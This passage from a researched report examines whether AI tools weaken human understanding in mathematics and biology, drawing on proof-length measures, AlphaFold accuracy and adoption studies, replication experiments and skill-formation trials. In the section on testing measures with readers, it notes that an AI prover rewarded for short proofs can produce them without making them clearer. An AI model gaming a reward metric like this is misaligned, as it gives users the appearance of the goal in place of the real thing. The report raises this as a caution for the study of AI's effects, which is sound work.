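Aryal also measured how well authors use the shortening available to them. Let S be the size of a proof without any intermediate claims, A its size with the best selection of the author's own claims, and G its size when a program names every repeated piece worth naming. The share of the available compression that a set of proofs achieves is

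sum of log₂(S/A) ÷ sum of log₂(S/G)

For a single proof with S = 100, A = 90 and G = 80, the share is 0.15/0.32, or about 47%.

| | Mathlib | Human research projects | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs that are longer with their claims than without | 13% | 26% | 40% |
| Share of available compression achieved | 73% | 61% | 31% |
| The same, for proofs that call no automation | 86% | 82% | 55% |

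The last row matters because Lean has commands that prove routine steps automatically and add long, repetitive arguments to the proof. OpenAI's proofs use these commands more often, which explains most of their extra length. It doesn't explain the superfluous claims, which are as common in proofs without automation.

AI-written proofs seem to differ in structure from human ones, but it is unclear how much this matters to a reader. Naming every repeated piece in OpenAI's proofs would shorten them by only about 8% on average. The measure also counts only exact repetition, so it misses what mathematicians gain when they state a general lemma and apply it to several different cases. The idea behind a proof is often in that kind of generalization.

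A more basic problem is that superfluous claims don't necessarily make a proof confusing. Aryal gives the example of a proof that if a ≤ b and b ≤ c, then a ≤ c + 1. The first step is to show that a ≤ c. The proof uses this claim only once, so it is waste by his formula, but most teachers would write it down. About three quarters of the intermediate claims in Mathlib are of this kind, and Aryal says that they organise a proof without shortening it. He presents his numbers as properties of the proofs, not as judgments of the mathematics.

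### How many fields a proof draws on

A proof may also be hard to follow because no single reader knows all the mathematics in it. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador sorted about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields and mapped five Lean proofs onto them. AI found the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result, and people found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

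One of his measures is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if all the steps are in one field and N if they are spread evenly over N fields. The other is the share of links between steps that connect different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with 12 fields and 29% of its links crossing fields.

Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that software generated the whole map. The software assigned each file to a field based on the file's name and the names of the results inside, so one misleading name can put every step in a file in the wrong field. The sorting was even rougher for Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes. Five proofs are also too few to separate the effect of AI from the effect of the theorem.

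Even a perfect map would not show that breadth makes a proof incomprehensible. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem also joins distant subjects, and specialists have been explaining it to each other for thirty years. Breadth is probably a better indicator of how many kinds of specialist a group needs, which would help an examiner decide whom to invite.

### What referees say about readability

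Human judgments of readability could be used to check all these measures. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) lists five jobs that referees do, including checking that the exposition is adequate, and says that a proof assistant does only one of them and part of another.

The First Proof project asks its referees about exposition directly. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes its aim as providing accurate information about what AI can do in mathematical research. Its referees considered both correctness and exposition but gave each solution one overall grade. According to Harvard FAS, a grade of "minor revisions" could mean either mathematical errors or inadequate citations, so the grade alone doesn't show how readable a solution was.

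The third batch, released on 14 October 2026, fixed this. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that 30 experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, on problems whose human solutions ran to at most twelve pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that two or three referees scored each submission's correctness from −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5. ProofCouncil, the most successful of the five AI systems, passed on nine of the ten problems but got full marks for exposition on only four, so at least one referee marked down the exposition in at least five of the solutions that passed.

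Tao says that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and hurry through the most interesting and novel parts. A proof can therefore be too long in some places and too short in others, which a word count wouldn't reveal. A referee notices this because she knows which step is hard.

A referee's rating of a proof comes closer to measuring comprehension than any measure computed from the proof so far, but it is still a judgment of the text rather than a test of whether readers understand it.

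### Trying the measures on readers

Nobody seems to have shown that any of these measures predicts how well people understand a proof. Citation distance may be the closest to having such evidence, since Li and colleagues cite earlier research on whether the distance between a premise and the step that uses it affects the legibility of machine-generated proofs. For the de Bruijn factor, Aryal's compression and Zador's count of fields, the link to comprehension is still a guess.

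The Euclid study has already produced most of the material for a proper test. Each of the 465 propositions now has Heath's proof and five AI proofs, nearly all short enough for a student to read in one sitting. An examiner could give each student one version at random, then ask the student to explain it, find a planted error and answer a what-if question, as in the primes exam. If students did worse on proofs with distant citations than on other proofs of the same length, that would be some evidence that citation distance reflects difficulty. The measure would still need to be tested on research papers, because a specialist on page 200 of a paper may get stuck for different reasons than a student reading one page of geometry.

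Any measure that passed would also need protection from Goodhart's law. Aryal notes that developers of AI provers already use many of these quantities as targets, and a system rewarded for short proofs can produce them without making the proofs easier to understand.

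## Do biologists understand more or less since AlphaFold?

Biologists have no equivalent of Lean. To find out whether a computer's prediction about a protein is right, someone has to do an experiment, which can take years. AlphaFold is a good case for studying what such predictions do to a field, because biologists have used it since July 2021 and keep a detailed public record of their experiments. (The name here means AlphaFold 2, the version released that year, unless another number follows it.)

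### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of typically several hundred amino acids that folds into a particular shape. The shape largely determines what the protein can do and which drugs can bind to it. Reading the order of the amino acids is cheap because DNA encodes it, but measuring the shape is slow and expensive. In the most common method, X-ray crystallography, scientists grow a crystal of the protein and work out the shape from how it scatters X-rays. One structure can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Scientists have measured the shapes of fewer than 0.1% of known proteins.

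AlphaFold starts from a protein's sequence and related sequences from other species. It can also use the measured structure of a similar protein, but it often does well without one. Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, explain that most of the useful information comes from the related sequences. Suppose positions 20 and 85 of a chain touch once the protein has folded. If a mutation puts a bulkier amino acid at position 20, the protein may work only if position 85 changes to a smaller one. The two positions therefore tend to change together across many species. The network can infer from many such patterns which parts of the chain lie close together. If a protein has few known relatives, AlphaFold has fewer patterns to use and tends to give its prediction a lower confidence score.

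AlphaFold's main confidence score, pLDDT, is a number from 0 to 100 for each amino acid. It estimates how well the predicted distances between that amino acid and its neighbours would match a measured structure. Biologists usually treat the details as reliable above 90, and between 70 and 90 they trust the path of the chain but not the position of every atom. Where the score is below 50, the protein often has no fixed shape.

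pLDDT only covers an amino acid's neighbourhood, so a protein made of two rigid parts can score above 90 in both even if the prediction puts them at the wrong angle to each other. A separate score, the predicted aligned error, helps detect such mistakes. For each pair of amino acids, it estimates how far out of place one would be if the predicted and true structures were lined up at the other.

### The end of the route without the route

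In 1969 the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that proteins can't find their folded shape by random search. A small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ different shapes. At 10¹³ shapes a second, trying them all would take about 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Yet many small proteins fold in less than a second. AlphaFold doesn't explain how they do this, because it predicts only the final shape and not the steps that lead to it.

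Lupas, Pereira and colleagues were among the assessors of the 2020 contest in which AlphaFold's predictions came close to the accuracy of experiments. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021), they concluded that for most proteins AlphaFold had solved the problem of predicting shape from sequence. They considered the objection that a solution implies understanding a matter of semantics, but they also listed what AlphaFold left out, including the folding route, how a protein changes shape as conditions change, and how it recognises its partners. These omissions make the dispute more than semantic, because someone who knows only the final shape can't say which mutation would make the chain fold wrongly, and misfolded proteins are involved in Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease.

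AlphaFold could have reduced biologists' understanding by removing a practical reason to study how proteins fold, since nobody now needs to know the mechanism to get the shape. It could also have increased it if most biologists only wanted the shape in order to study what the protein does, since they can now start on that sooner.

Biologists were predicting protein structures without explaining how proteins fold long before AlphaFold, so the pessimistic reading puts too much of the blame on it. Lupas and colleagues recount that by the early 2000s, methods based on the physics of folding worked only for small proteins, and researchers predicted structures mainly by statistical comparison with related proteins. To show that AlphaFold made things worse, someone would have to compare the amount of research on folding mechanisms before and after 2021, and nobody seems to have done so.

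A network that predicts shapes this well might still have learned something about how proteins fold. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) tested this on 170 proteins with laboratory data on their folding. The researchers recorded the shapes that eight prediction programs produced before their final answers, and checked whether these correctly showed the protein folding in a single step or passing through an intermediate shape. AlphaFold was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 66% for a rule based only on the length of the chain. Most of the programs were also no better than chance at predicting which parts of the protein form first.

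The test used only one AlphaFold run per protein, so AlphaFold's figure is uncertain, and DeepMind did not design the program to imitate folding. But the test shows that excellent predictions of a protein's final shape are poor evidence of an explanation of how it folds.

Research on folding has continued, partly with AlphaFold's help. *FoldPAthreader* describes a program that predicts a protein's folding route by searching AlphaFold's database for the protein's distant relatives. Its developers call AlphaFold a black box, but they used its predictions to find that the parts of a protein that evolution has conserved tend to form first. If that holds up, it explains a small part of how proteins fold, which AlphaFold doesn't explain.

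### How often confident predictions are wrong

Ortmann's defence of relying on opaque AI, described earlier, depends on convincing tests of the AI's reliability. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) reports a particularly careful test. An X-ray experiment produces a map of where a protein's electrons are, and a scientist then fits a model of the atoms into the map. Most tests compare AlphaFold's prediction with that model, which could contain mistakes. Terwilliger and colleagues instead compared 102 predictions with maps calculated without the scientists' models. They used AlphaFold's predictions to calculate the maps, so any bias should have been in AlphaFold's favour.

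A perfect match between a structure and its map would score 1. The scientists' models scored 0.86 on average, and AlphaFold's predictions scored 0.56. Many predictions fitted remarkably well, but others were distorted or wrong in their details, even where AlphaFold's confidence score was very high. The next table compares the predictions with the scientists' models. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two carbon atoms joined by a single bond are about 1.5 Å apart.

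| pLDDT | Median error | Amino acids more than 2 Å out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |

Proteins are flexible, so two experiments on the same protein also disagree a little. When scientists crystallised the same protein in two different ways, the median difference between the structures was 0.3 Å, half the error of AlphaFold's most confident predictions.

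AlphaFold's confidence score is useful because errors become more common as it falls. But a biologist who treats every prediction scored above 90 as settled will misplace one amino acid in ten by more than the length of a chemical bond. Errors of that size hardly matter for recognising that two proteins are distantly related, but they could ruin the design of a drug that has to fit a small pocket.

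AlphaFold was no more reliable for the parts of proteins that biologists cared about most. The papers describing these proteins named 733 amino acids in their text. The predicted side-chain position clearly contradicted the map for 53 of them (7%), the same rate as in the rest of these proteins.

These figures all describe AlphaFold rather than the biologists who use it. The study's best evidence of understanding is that Terwilliger and colleagues could explain some of what AlphaFold misses. AlphaFold doesn't account for the small molecules bound to a protein, chemical changes to its amino acids, or its surroundings. A biologist who knows this can expect errors in the predicted structure of a protein that changes shape when a drug binds to it, even if its pLDDT (AlphaFold's confidence score) is high.

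### What happened to the experiments

Hill and Stein found no decline in deposits to the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, after AlphaFold's release. If biologists had simply accepted AlphaFold's predictions, they would have measured fewer structures. The study counted 61,638 deposits between 2017 and early 2024, after removing near-duplicates. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of that period used data collected after the release, so laboratories were not just finishing old projects.

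Steady deposits show that the field still has people who can measure a protein's structure without relying on a prediction. They are weaker evidence that the experiments are still needed. Hill and Stein point out that scientists may keep doing the work they trained for after it stops being useful, although leading journals still publish the results at about the same rate.

Crystallographers have changed how they work, however. X-ray data are much easier to interpret with a similar structure as a starting point, and before 2021 that structure had to be one already measured. Lupas and colleagues failed for almost a decade to solve one protein's structure from their X-ray data, then succeeded by starting from an AlphaFold prediction. By the end of the period Hill and Stein studied, AlphaFold supplied the starting model for more than half of the structures that had a reported starting model but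 no close measured relative.

This creates a risk that mistakes in the prediction survive into the finished structure, making the experiment a weaker check on AlphaFold. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) provides some reassurance. It uses R-free, a standard measure of how well a finished structure fits X-ray data that the scientist set aside while building it. Structures from papers citing AlphaFold fitted worse on average, but the difference disappeared among structures made from equally sharp data. Biologists seem to use AlphaFold on harder proteins without doing worse work on them.

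The most widely quoted figures come from an evaluation by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, followed researchers before and after they first built on AlphaFold and compared them with other structural biologists who had similar publication records, fields and locations. Those who built on AlphaFold deposited about 45% more structures, and 49% more structures of proteins that nobody had measured before. For whole laboratories, the increases were 27% and 44%.

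Ambitious researchers may be quicker to adopt new tools. To check this, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked at people who built on other recent advances in structural biology, and mostly found no significant increase. This weakens the objection, but researchers who chose AlphaFold might still have been about to expand their work. Innovation Growth Lab's *Impacts of AI in science* also acknowledges that DeepMind supported the evaluation, so Hill and Stein's separate analysis of the same archive is useful.

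A 45% increase among users and an unchanged total can both be roughly right. Sun and colleagues found that about 20% of the structures deposited in 2024 came with papers citing AlphaFold. If AlphaFold led the researchers behind those structures to deposit 45% more, they would have deposited about 14 structures without it for every 20 they deposited with it. The total would then be only about 7% higher because of AlphaFold, which is easy to miss in data that vary from quarter to quarter.

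Counts of users are even weaker evidence about understanding. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson estimate that about 778,000 researchers have used AlphaFold or something derived from it in their methods. Only about 62,500 of them wrote papers that cite AlphaFold directly. The others are linked to it through chains of citations, for example because they used a method from a paper that had used AlphaFold. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that more than 200,000 papers have incorporated elements of AlphaFold in their methods. These figures show influence, but some of the researchers counted may not know that AlphaFold contributed to their work.

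### Familiar proteins or new ones?

AlphaFold could also have changed which proteins biologists try to understand. It might draw them to neglected proteins by providing a first look at those proteins' shapes, or back to familiar ones, where its predictions help most with further experiments. Studies of the same archive have reached conflicting conclusions.

Sun and colleagues counted a structure as new if nobody had previously deposited one from the same group of closely similar proteins. The share of new structures in an average project had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. After AlphaFold's release it stopped falling, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the earlier trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins with high-confidence predictions.

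Mohnen and Gans compared about 530,000 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold predicts confidently. After AlphaFold's release, structure deposits rose by 41% for fully covered proteins relative to those with no confident prediction. The increase came from further work on proteins that researchers had already measured. First structures of unmeasured proteins didn't increase, and structures with an entirely new fold fell by 62%. They warn that part of the decline in first structures had started before AlphaFold.

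The findings differ partly because the two teams define novelty differently. Sun and colleagues group proteins that share at least 70% of their sequence, but proteins that share more than 30% almost always have the same overall fold. A protein that is 50% identical to a measured one can therefore count as new for Sun and colleagues but close to existing knowledge for Mohnen and Gans. Biologists may be moving to new proteins that resemble ones they already know. The definitions don't explain the whole conflict, because the two teams also disagree about whether first structures became more common where predictions are good.

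More work on familiar proteins doesn't necessarily harm understanding. In Mohnen and Gans's comparison, follow-up structures that show a protein in a new shape or bound to another molecule roughly doubled. Such structures can show how a protein works, which a single static shape often can't. The loss would come later, because future AI systems will train on today's experiments and have fewer examples of unusual proteins.

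### From shapes to functions

The case for optimism rests on the much larger group of biologists who use protein structures without measuring them. Hill and Stein studied this group through SwissProt, a database whose curators read the literature on each protein and keep only papers with strong evidence. Leaving out papers that only report structures, they compared proteins that already had a measured structure in 2021, for which AlphaFold added little, with proteins that didn't. Research on the previously unmeasured proteins grew by 16 to 25% relative to the others, and the increase reached 35 to 40% by 2024. This relative growth included papers on what the proteins do, how they interact and how they contribute to disease.

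One paper in the database illustrates how AlphaFold can help biologists understand more. The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory had found that zebrafish eggs need a protein called Bouncer for fertilisation, but didn't know how Bouncer recognises sperm. AlphaFold predicted the shape of Tmem81, a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. This led her team to suspect that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins to form a complex that binds to Bouncer, and they confirmed it with experiments. They can now explain how the egg recognises sperm and predict what would happen if one of the proteins were missing.

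This is the best evidence that biologists understand more since AlphaFold, but counting papers can't show how many of them explain as much as Pauli's. Curators are more selective than a keyword search, yet a paper that meets their standards may report where in the body a protein occurs without explaining how it works.

Drug research suggests that knowing a protein's shape is of limited use by itself. An early step in finding a drug is to test which small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no increase in published tests of this kind on the previously unmeasured proteins, although their estimate is imprecise and companies keep much of this work secret. They suggest that nobody will invest in such tests until biologists know what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease. If so, the missing knowledge is mostly about function, and AlphaFold's predictions can only help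 people look for it.

### Could outsiders check and rebuild AlphaFold?

A field that depends on a tool is safer if people outside the company that made it can examine and rebuild it. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021, but the models needed to produce its intermediate shapes weren't public. Outeiral and colleagues had to ask DeepMind to produce these shapes for their folding study, though they could modify the other seven programs themselves.

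AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. DeepMind published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Scientists could use it only through a server that Mohnen and Gans describe as restricted and non-commercial. Many protested that they couldn't properly check a method they couldn't run themselves. DeepMind released the code that November and made the trained network available to academics on request.

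By then other groups were already rebuilding the system from its published description. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made one version, Boltz-1, and released the code for both training and running it. The field therefore passed a kind of reconstruction test, in which outsiders made a comparable tool within months. They could do this because the paper described the method in detail and the measured structures needed for training were public. If a company kept both secret, outsiders might not be able to rebuild its tool.

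Rebuilding AlphaFold also lets people do things the original developers didn't support. OpenFold is an outside group's version of AlphaFold 2 that others can retrain. *AlphaFold as a prior* (2026) reports a method called ROCKET that uses X-ray and electron microscope data to correct OpenFold's predictions. But a rebuilt network is as hard to interpret as the original, so it gives outsiders only part of what Ratti calls epistemic control.

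### Looking for biology inside the models

Some researchers hope to learn biology from the networks themselves. Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford University examined ESM-2, a network trained on protein sequences, and found patterns of activity inside it that correspond to binding sites and other features biologists had already named. This is good evidence that the network represents something real. Biologists would learn more from a pattern that matched nothing they knew, if an experiment then showed what it meant. The chess study described earlier tried to do this by keeping only concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't.

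Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, compares such networks to measuring instruments whose behaviour depends on their training data as well as their design. She warns that explaining why a network gave an answer may do little to show that the answer is valid for a new purpose. For example, a biologist who learned that a network had predicted a binding site from four particular amino acids would still need an experiment to find out whether anything binds there.

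DeepMind's AlphaGenome 2, released on 11 November 2026, predicts how cells read DNA, including the effects of small genetic differences between people. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 034* that, on one benchmark, it found 30% of the variants known to cause differences in immune cells. This was nearly double the previous version's 16%, but it still missed most of them.

AlphaGenome 2 also comes with an atlas that links genes to enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that increase a gene's activity. These links are closer to explanations than a list of harmful variants would be, because biologists can test them by experiment. If an enhancer controls a gene, disabling it should usually reduce the gene's activity. Testing a random sample of links this way would show how reliable the atlas is, and asking specialists to predict the results beforehand would show how much they understand about gene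 control.

### A discovery with no known function

AI systems can now also find things without being asked to explain them. Torres (2026) reports in *No. 027* that about 950 Claude agents searched a sequence database for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and repeating DNA like that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Human scientists did all the biochemical work. When Anthropic announced the discovery on 23 September 2026, the scientists hadn't worked out what the system does.

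The enzyme system is real, but biologists do not yet understand its role in the virus. We can infer little from this about whether AI is damaging biology, because people have also made discoveries they could not yet explain. Japanese researchers reported the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, but it was not until 2007 that an experiment showed they help bacteria resist viruses. It would be worrying if agents found hundreds of such systems a year and biologists explained only a few, creating a backlog like the one in mathematics. To detect such a backlog, biologists would need to record the date of each discovery, the date someone established the system's function, and the experiment that established it.

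### Testing biologists as well as AlphaFold

Together, these studies make it likely that biologists now understand more about what many proteins do, and they give little reason to think that knowledge of folding has declined. But none of them asked biologists to explain anything. For a firmer answer, researchers would need to measure what people can explain and correct.

One measure is how often biologists run experiments that could show a prediction to be wrong. Mohnen and Gans found that repeat measurements of the same parts of a protein rose by 176% for fully covered proteins. This might mean that biologists are checking AlphaFold more, or just that repeat measurements have become cheaper. The Protein Data Bank could help distinguish these explanations by asking depositors whether they looked at a prediction first, and where it disagreed with their data. Laboratories choose proteins that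 interest them and are feasible to measure, so funders should also pay for experiments on some proteins chosen at random.

Another indicator is how many mechanisms biologists have explained. Reviewers could check a random sample of papers that rely on AlphaFold for a claim about how the protein works and an experiment that tests the claim by changing something. Pauli's paper would count, unlike one that only displays a predicted shape. Comparing the share of papers that qualify with the share among similar papers from before 2021 would show whether biologists are explaining more mechanisms or only publishing more papers.

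The most direct test is whether biologists can diagnose AlphaFold's failures. An examiner could take predictions for proteins whose measured structures aren't yet public, and ask structural biologists to mark the regions they distrust and say why. The biologists would have AlphaFold's confidence scores (pLDDT) but no other AI help, and they would have to do better than the scores alone, since anyone can mark the regions where pLDDT is low. Suppose 10 regions turn out to be wrong, and the scores alone would have caught 6. If the biologists catch 8 without raising more false alarms, and can explain the 2 extra ones, they understand something about these proteins that the scores don't capture.

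## Could people redo the work without the AI?

A biologist who can tell where AlphaFold has gone wrong might still be stuck if she lost access to it. Whether a community could carry on without a particular AI system therefore has to be tested directly. Outside groups passed one such test when they rebuilt AlphaFold 3 while its code was secret, but most AI results are never tested this way. Scientists do redo each other's work, but usually in ways that wouldn't show whether people could manage without the AI.

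### Three ways to redo a result

Suppose an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, has studied how a bacterium responds to an antibiotic. It used data from RNA sequencing, which measures how active each gene is by counting the RNA copies that cells make of it. The agent reports that 40 genes became more active after exposure to the drug.

The quickest check is to rerun the agent's code on the same data. If it produces the same 40 genes, the published list came from that code. A more demanding check is to repeat the study independently, by growing new bacteria or writing a new analysis. If the two lists agree, the finding probably doesn't depend on one laboratory's habits or one programming mistake. The third option is a reconstruction test, in which people try to reach the result, or rebuild the argument for it, without the AI.

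| | What people start with | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | The same data and code | The code produces the published numbers |
| Repeating independently | The same question | The finding survives new data or a new analysis |
| Reconstructing | The question and usually the data, but no AI | People can do the work themselves |

Only the reconstruction test measures what people can do. AI agents can rerun code, and increasingly they can repeat a whole analysis, so a field could pass the first two checks even if none of its members could do the work.

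People may be able to rerun an analysis without AI and still be unable to reconstruct it. *Standardizing RNA-seq Analysis of Fungal Pathogens Using BRC-Analytics and Agentic AI* describes an AI-assisted analysis published with notebooks (files that combine code with its results) that reproduce the custom parts of the work without AI. This is good practice because readers can check the numbers without an AI system. But someone can run a notebook without knowing why any of its steps is there. To test reconstruction, an examiner would give a biologist the raw data and the question, but not the notebook. The biologist could study the AI's result beforehand, as in a comprehension exam.

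Besides skill, people need the data and equipment, and money to pay for both. If the result is a prediction from a trained network, they may also need the network itself, or enough information to train another. Some of these resources are out of reach for almost everyone. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate of $2.6 billion for bringing a new drug to market, and note that testing a theory in particle physics can require a machine like the Large Hadron Collider. In such fields, people can reconstruct only part of a result, such as the analysis of existing data.

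A team can fail to redo the work for reasons other than forgetting how, so the examiner should record the reason. A grant would solve a shortage of computer time within months, but if nobody on the team knew how to choose a statistical model, the field might need years to train people who do.

### What reruns and repeats miss

Rerunning a study's code repeats any mistakes in it. Singh, Reyes Retana Torre and Jones (2026), in *AI is writing more research code Who is reviewing it?*, describe an audit of 110 articles in leading economics and political science journals. The auditors could reproduce 85% of the articles by rerunning their code, but found substantive coding errors in 26 articles. Only 16 or 17 articles failed the rerun, so at least nine of those with errors must have passed. The errors included duplicate observations, wrongly coded treatment variables and statistical models that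 differed from those in the text.

AI is also starting to do reruns. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran an automated workflow on the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. For 3,460 of them (78%), it flagged discrepancies in the article or its appendices. These results are very useful for correcting the literature, though a discrepancy in an appendix may not affect an article's conclusions. They are weak evidence about economists' skills, because the rate at which articles pass could rise or fall without those skills changing.

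Independent repeats by AI have a different weakness. According to Torres (2026), in *No. 033*, researchers asked thirty agents to replicate one published RNA-sequencing study of a bacterium and got 18 incompatible pipelines. A pipeline is the chain of steps from raw data to result. In RNA sequencing, the analyst discards bad readings, matches the rest to genes, counts them, and decides which differences are too large to be chance. There are several defensible ways to do most of these steps, so two careful agents can easily build different pipelines.

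Human analysts also choose different methods. In a 2020 study, 70 teams of brain-imaging researchers analysed the same scans, and no two chose the same workflow. Different pipelines can also lead to the same conclusion. Galaxy's *Eight LLMs, one RNA-seq dataset* (2026) reports that six of eight AI models reproduced the main result of a study of the fungus *Candida auris*. The 18 pipelines therefore don't show that agents are worse analysts than people, but they do show that a second agent's answer can't settle which choices suit the data, so someone still has to be able to judge that.

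The same project audited 48 published analyses and found one result that came from a test file of 1,000 cells instead of the full set of 5,613 that the paper cited. It proposes having agents work through public platforms that record every input, setting and output, such as Galaxy, a free collection of biological software. This doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. Qiu, Lyra and Goecks (2026), in *Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy*, gave four AI models 160 tasks, three times with Galaxy and three times with code the agents wrote themselves, and accuracy was about the same. A complete record makes an analysis much easier to reconstruct, but it still takes someone who knows the experiment to notice that 1,000 is the wrong number of cells.

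### Teams with AI, without it, and under it

Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran the largest direct comparison in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. At seven events between February and November 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and each team to one of three conditions. Human-only teams could not use AI. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article or look at the data and code themselves.

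Each team had seven hours with a published social science article and its original code. It had to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks, which are further analyses to see whether the findings held up. An error counted as major if it could affect the article's claims.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
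| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average minutes to reproduce them | 82 | 93 | 180 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

Human-only teams found more than twice as many major errors as AI-assisted teams. This is the most worrying result in the study, because human checkers are supposed to find errors. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the human-only teams varied a great deal, and those using the statistics program Stata did much better than everyone else. When Brodeur and colleagues instead compared the share of known errors that each team missed, AI-assisted teams were only about four percentage points worse than human-only teams, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The average miss rate across all teams was 85%, so people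 weren't very good at finding errors with or without AI.

The AI-led figures are out of date. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4o at the time, and automated checkers have since become much better. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) measured how many known errors AI systems find in evaluations of public policies. The first reasoning models found around 30%. About eighteen months later, in July 2026, the best model found 99% in the part of the benchmark that tests single errors.

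The human-only figures aren't outdated in the same way, because they measure people's performance. They record what 92 researchers could do in a day without AI in 2024, when most had presumably trained before ChatGPT existed. The teams had the original authors' code, so this wasn't a full reconstruction test. But if someone repeated the human-only test in 2028 with new researchers and similar articles, and they found fewer errors, that would be evidence of lost capability.

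### Learning with the AI on, then working with it off

No one has yet published such a rerun, so the evidence on whether AI weakens people's skills comes from other kinds of research. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. More than half of the programmers had at least seven years' experience. Half of the group could use an AI assistant that was able to write the complete solution. Everyone was told to finish two tasks as fast as possible, with a limit of 35 minutes, and then took a quiz without AI.

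Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports in its summary that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap is about 0.74 standard deviations (one standard deviation is a typical difference between a person's score and the average). With 26 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. The measured gap was widest on debugging, the skill people need most to check an AI system's code. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a lot of time writing questions to the assistant.

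Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts | 65% | 22 |
| Handed over the whole task | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with a question or two, then left all the code to it | 35% | 22 |
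| Had it find and fix their errors | 24% | 31 |

Asking questions may be good advice, but this result is weak evidence for it. People chose their own way of working, so the ones who asked questions may simply have been more interested in Trio. The groups were also small, with 26 people split into six groups of about four each.

A school experiment gives better evidence on this point because the researchers randomly chose which kind of AI each class received. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-4 on nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One worked like an ordinary chatbot, and the other gave hints that teachers had helped design. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. In the exam that followed, which they took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower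 than students who had practiced without AI, while the hints group did about as well as those students.

Other trials have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 participants in which access to an AI assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. In another set of trials, totaling 1,222 people, AI lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42, mainly among those who asked for solutions rather than hints. In a separate trial with 117 people, using ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what people learned.

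The Trio experiment is the most relevant of these to working scientists, who often have to learn new software under time pressure. But it lasted only about an hour, so it can't show whether the AI users would have caught up after a month of using the library. The school trial followed learners for longer, but teenagers revising for an exam have different reasons to learn than scientists who need a method for their own projects.

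All of these studies are about people failing to acquire a skill. The best-known evidence on losing a skill comes from Polish endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and remove growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Four clinics introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots, then used it for only some examinations. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, 795 in the three months before the system was introduced and 648 in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

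That is a large drop for experienced doctors in a few months, and it happened in real work. But the study was observational, so the patients examined without AI after the change may have differed from those examined before it, and the doctors may have been busier. The skill also depends on steady visual attention, which could fade faster than knowing how to design an experiment. The result is probably more relevant to a laboratory scientist who inspects cells under a microscope than to a theorist.

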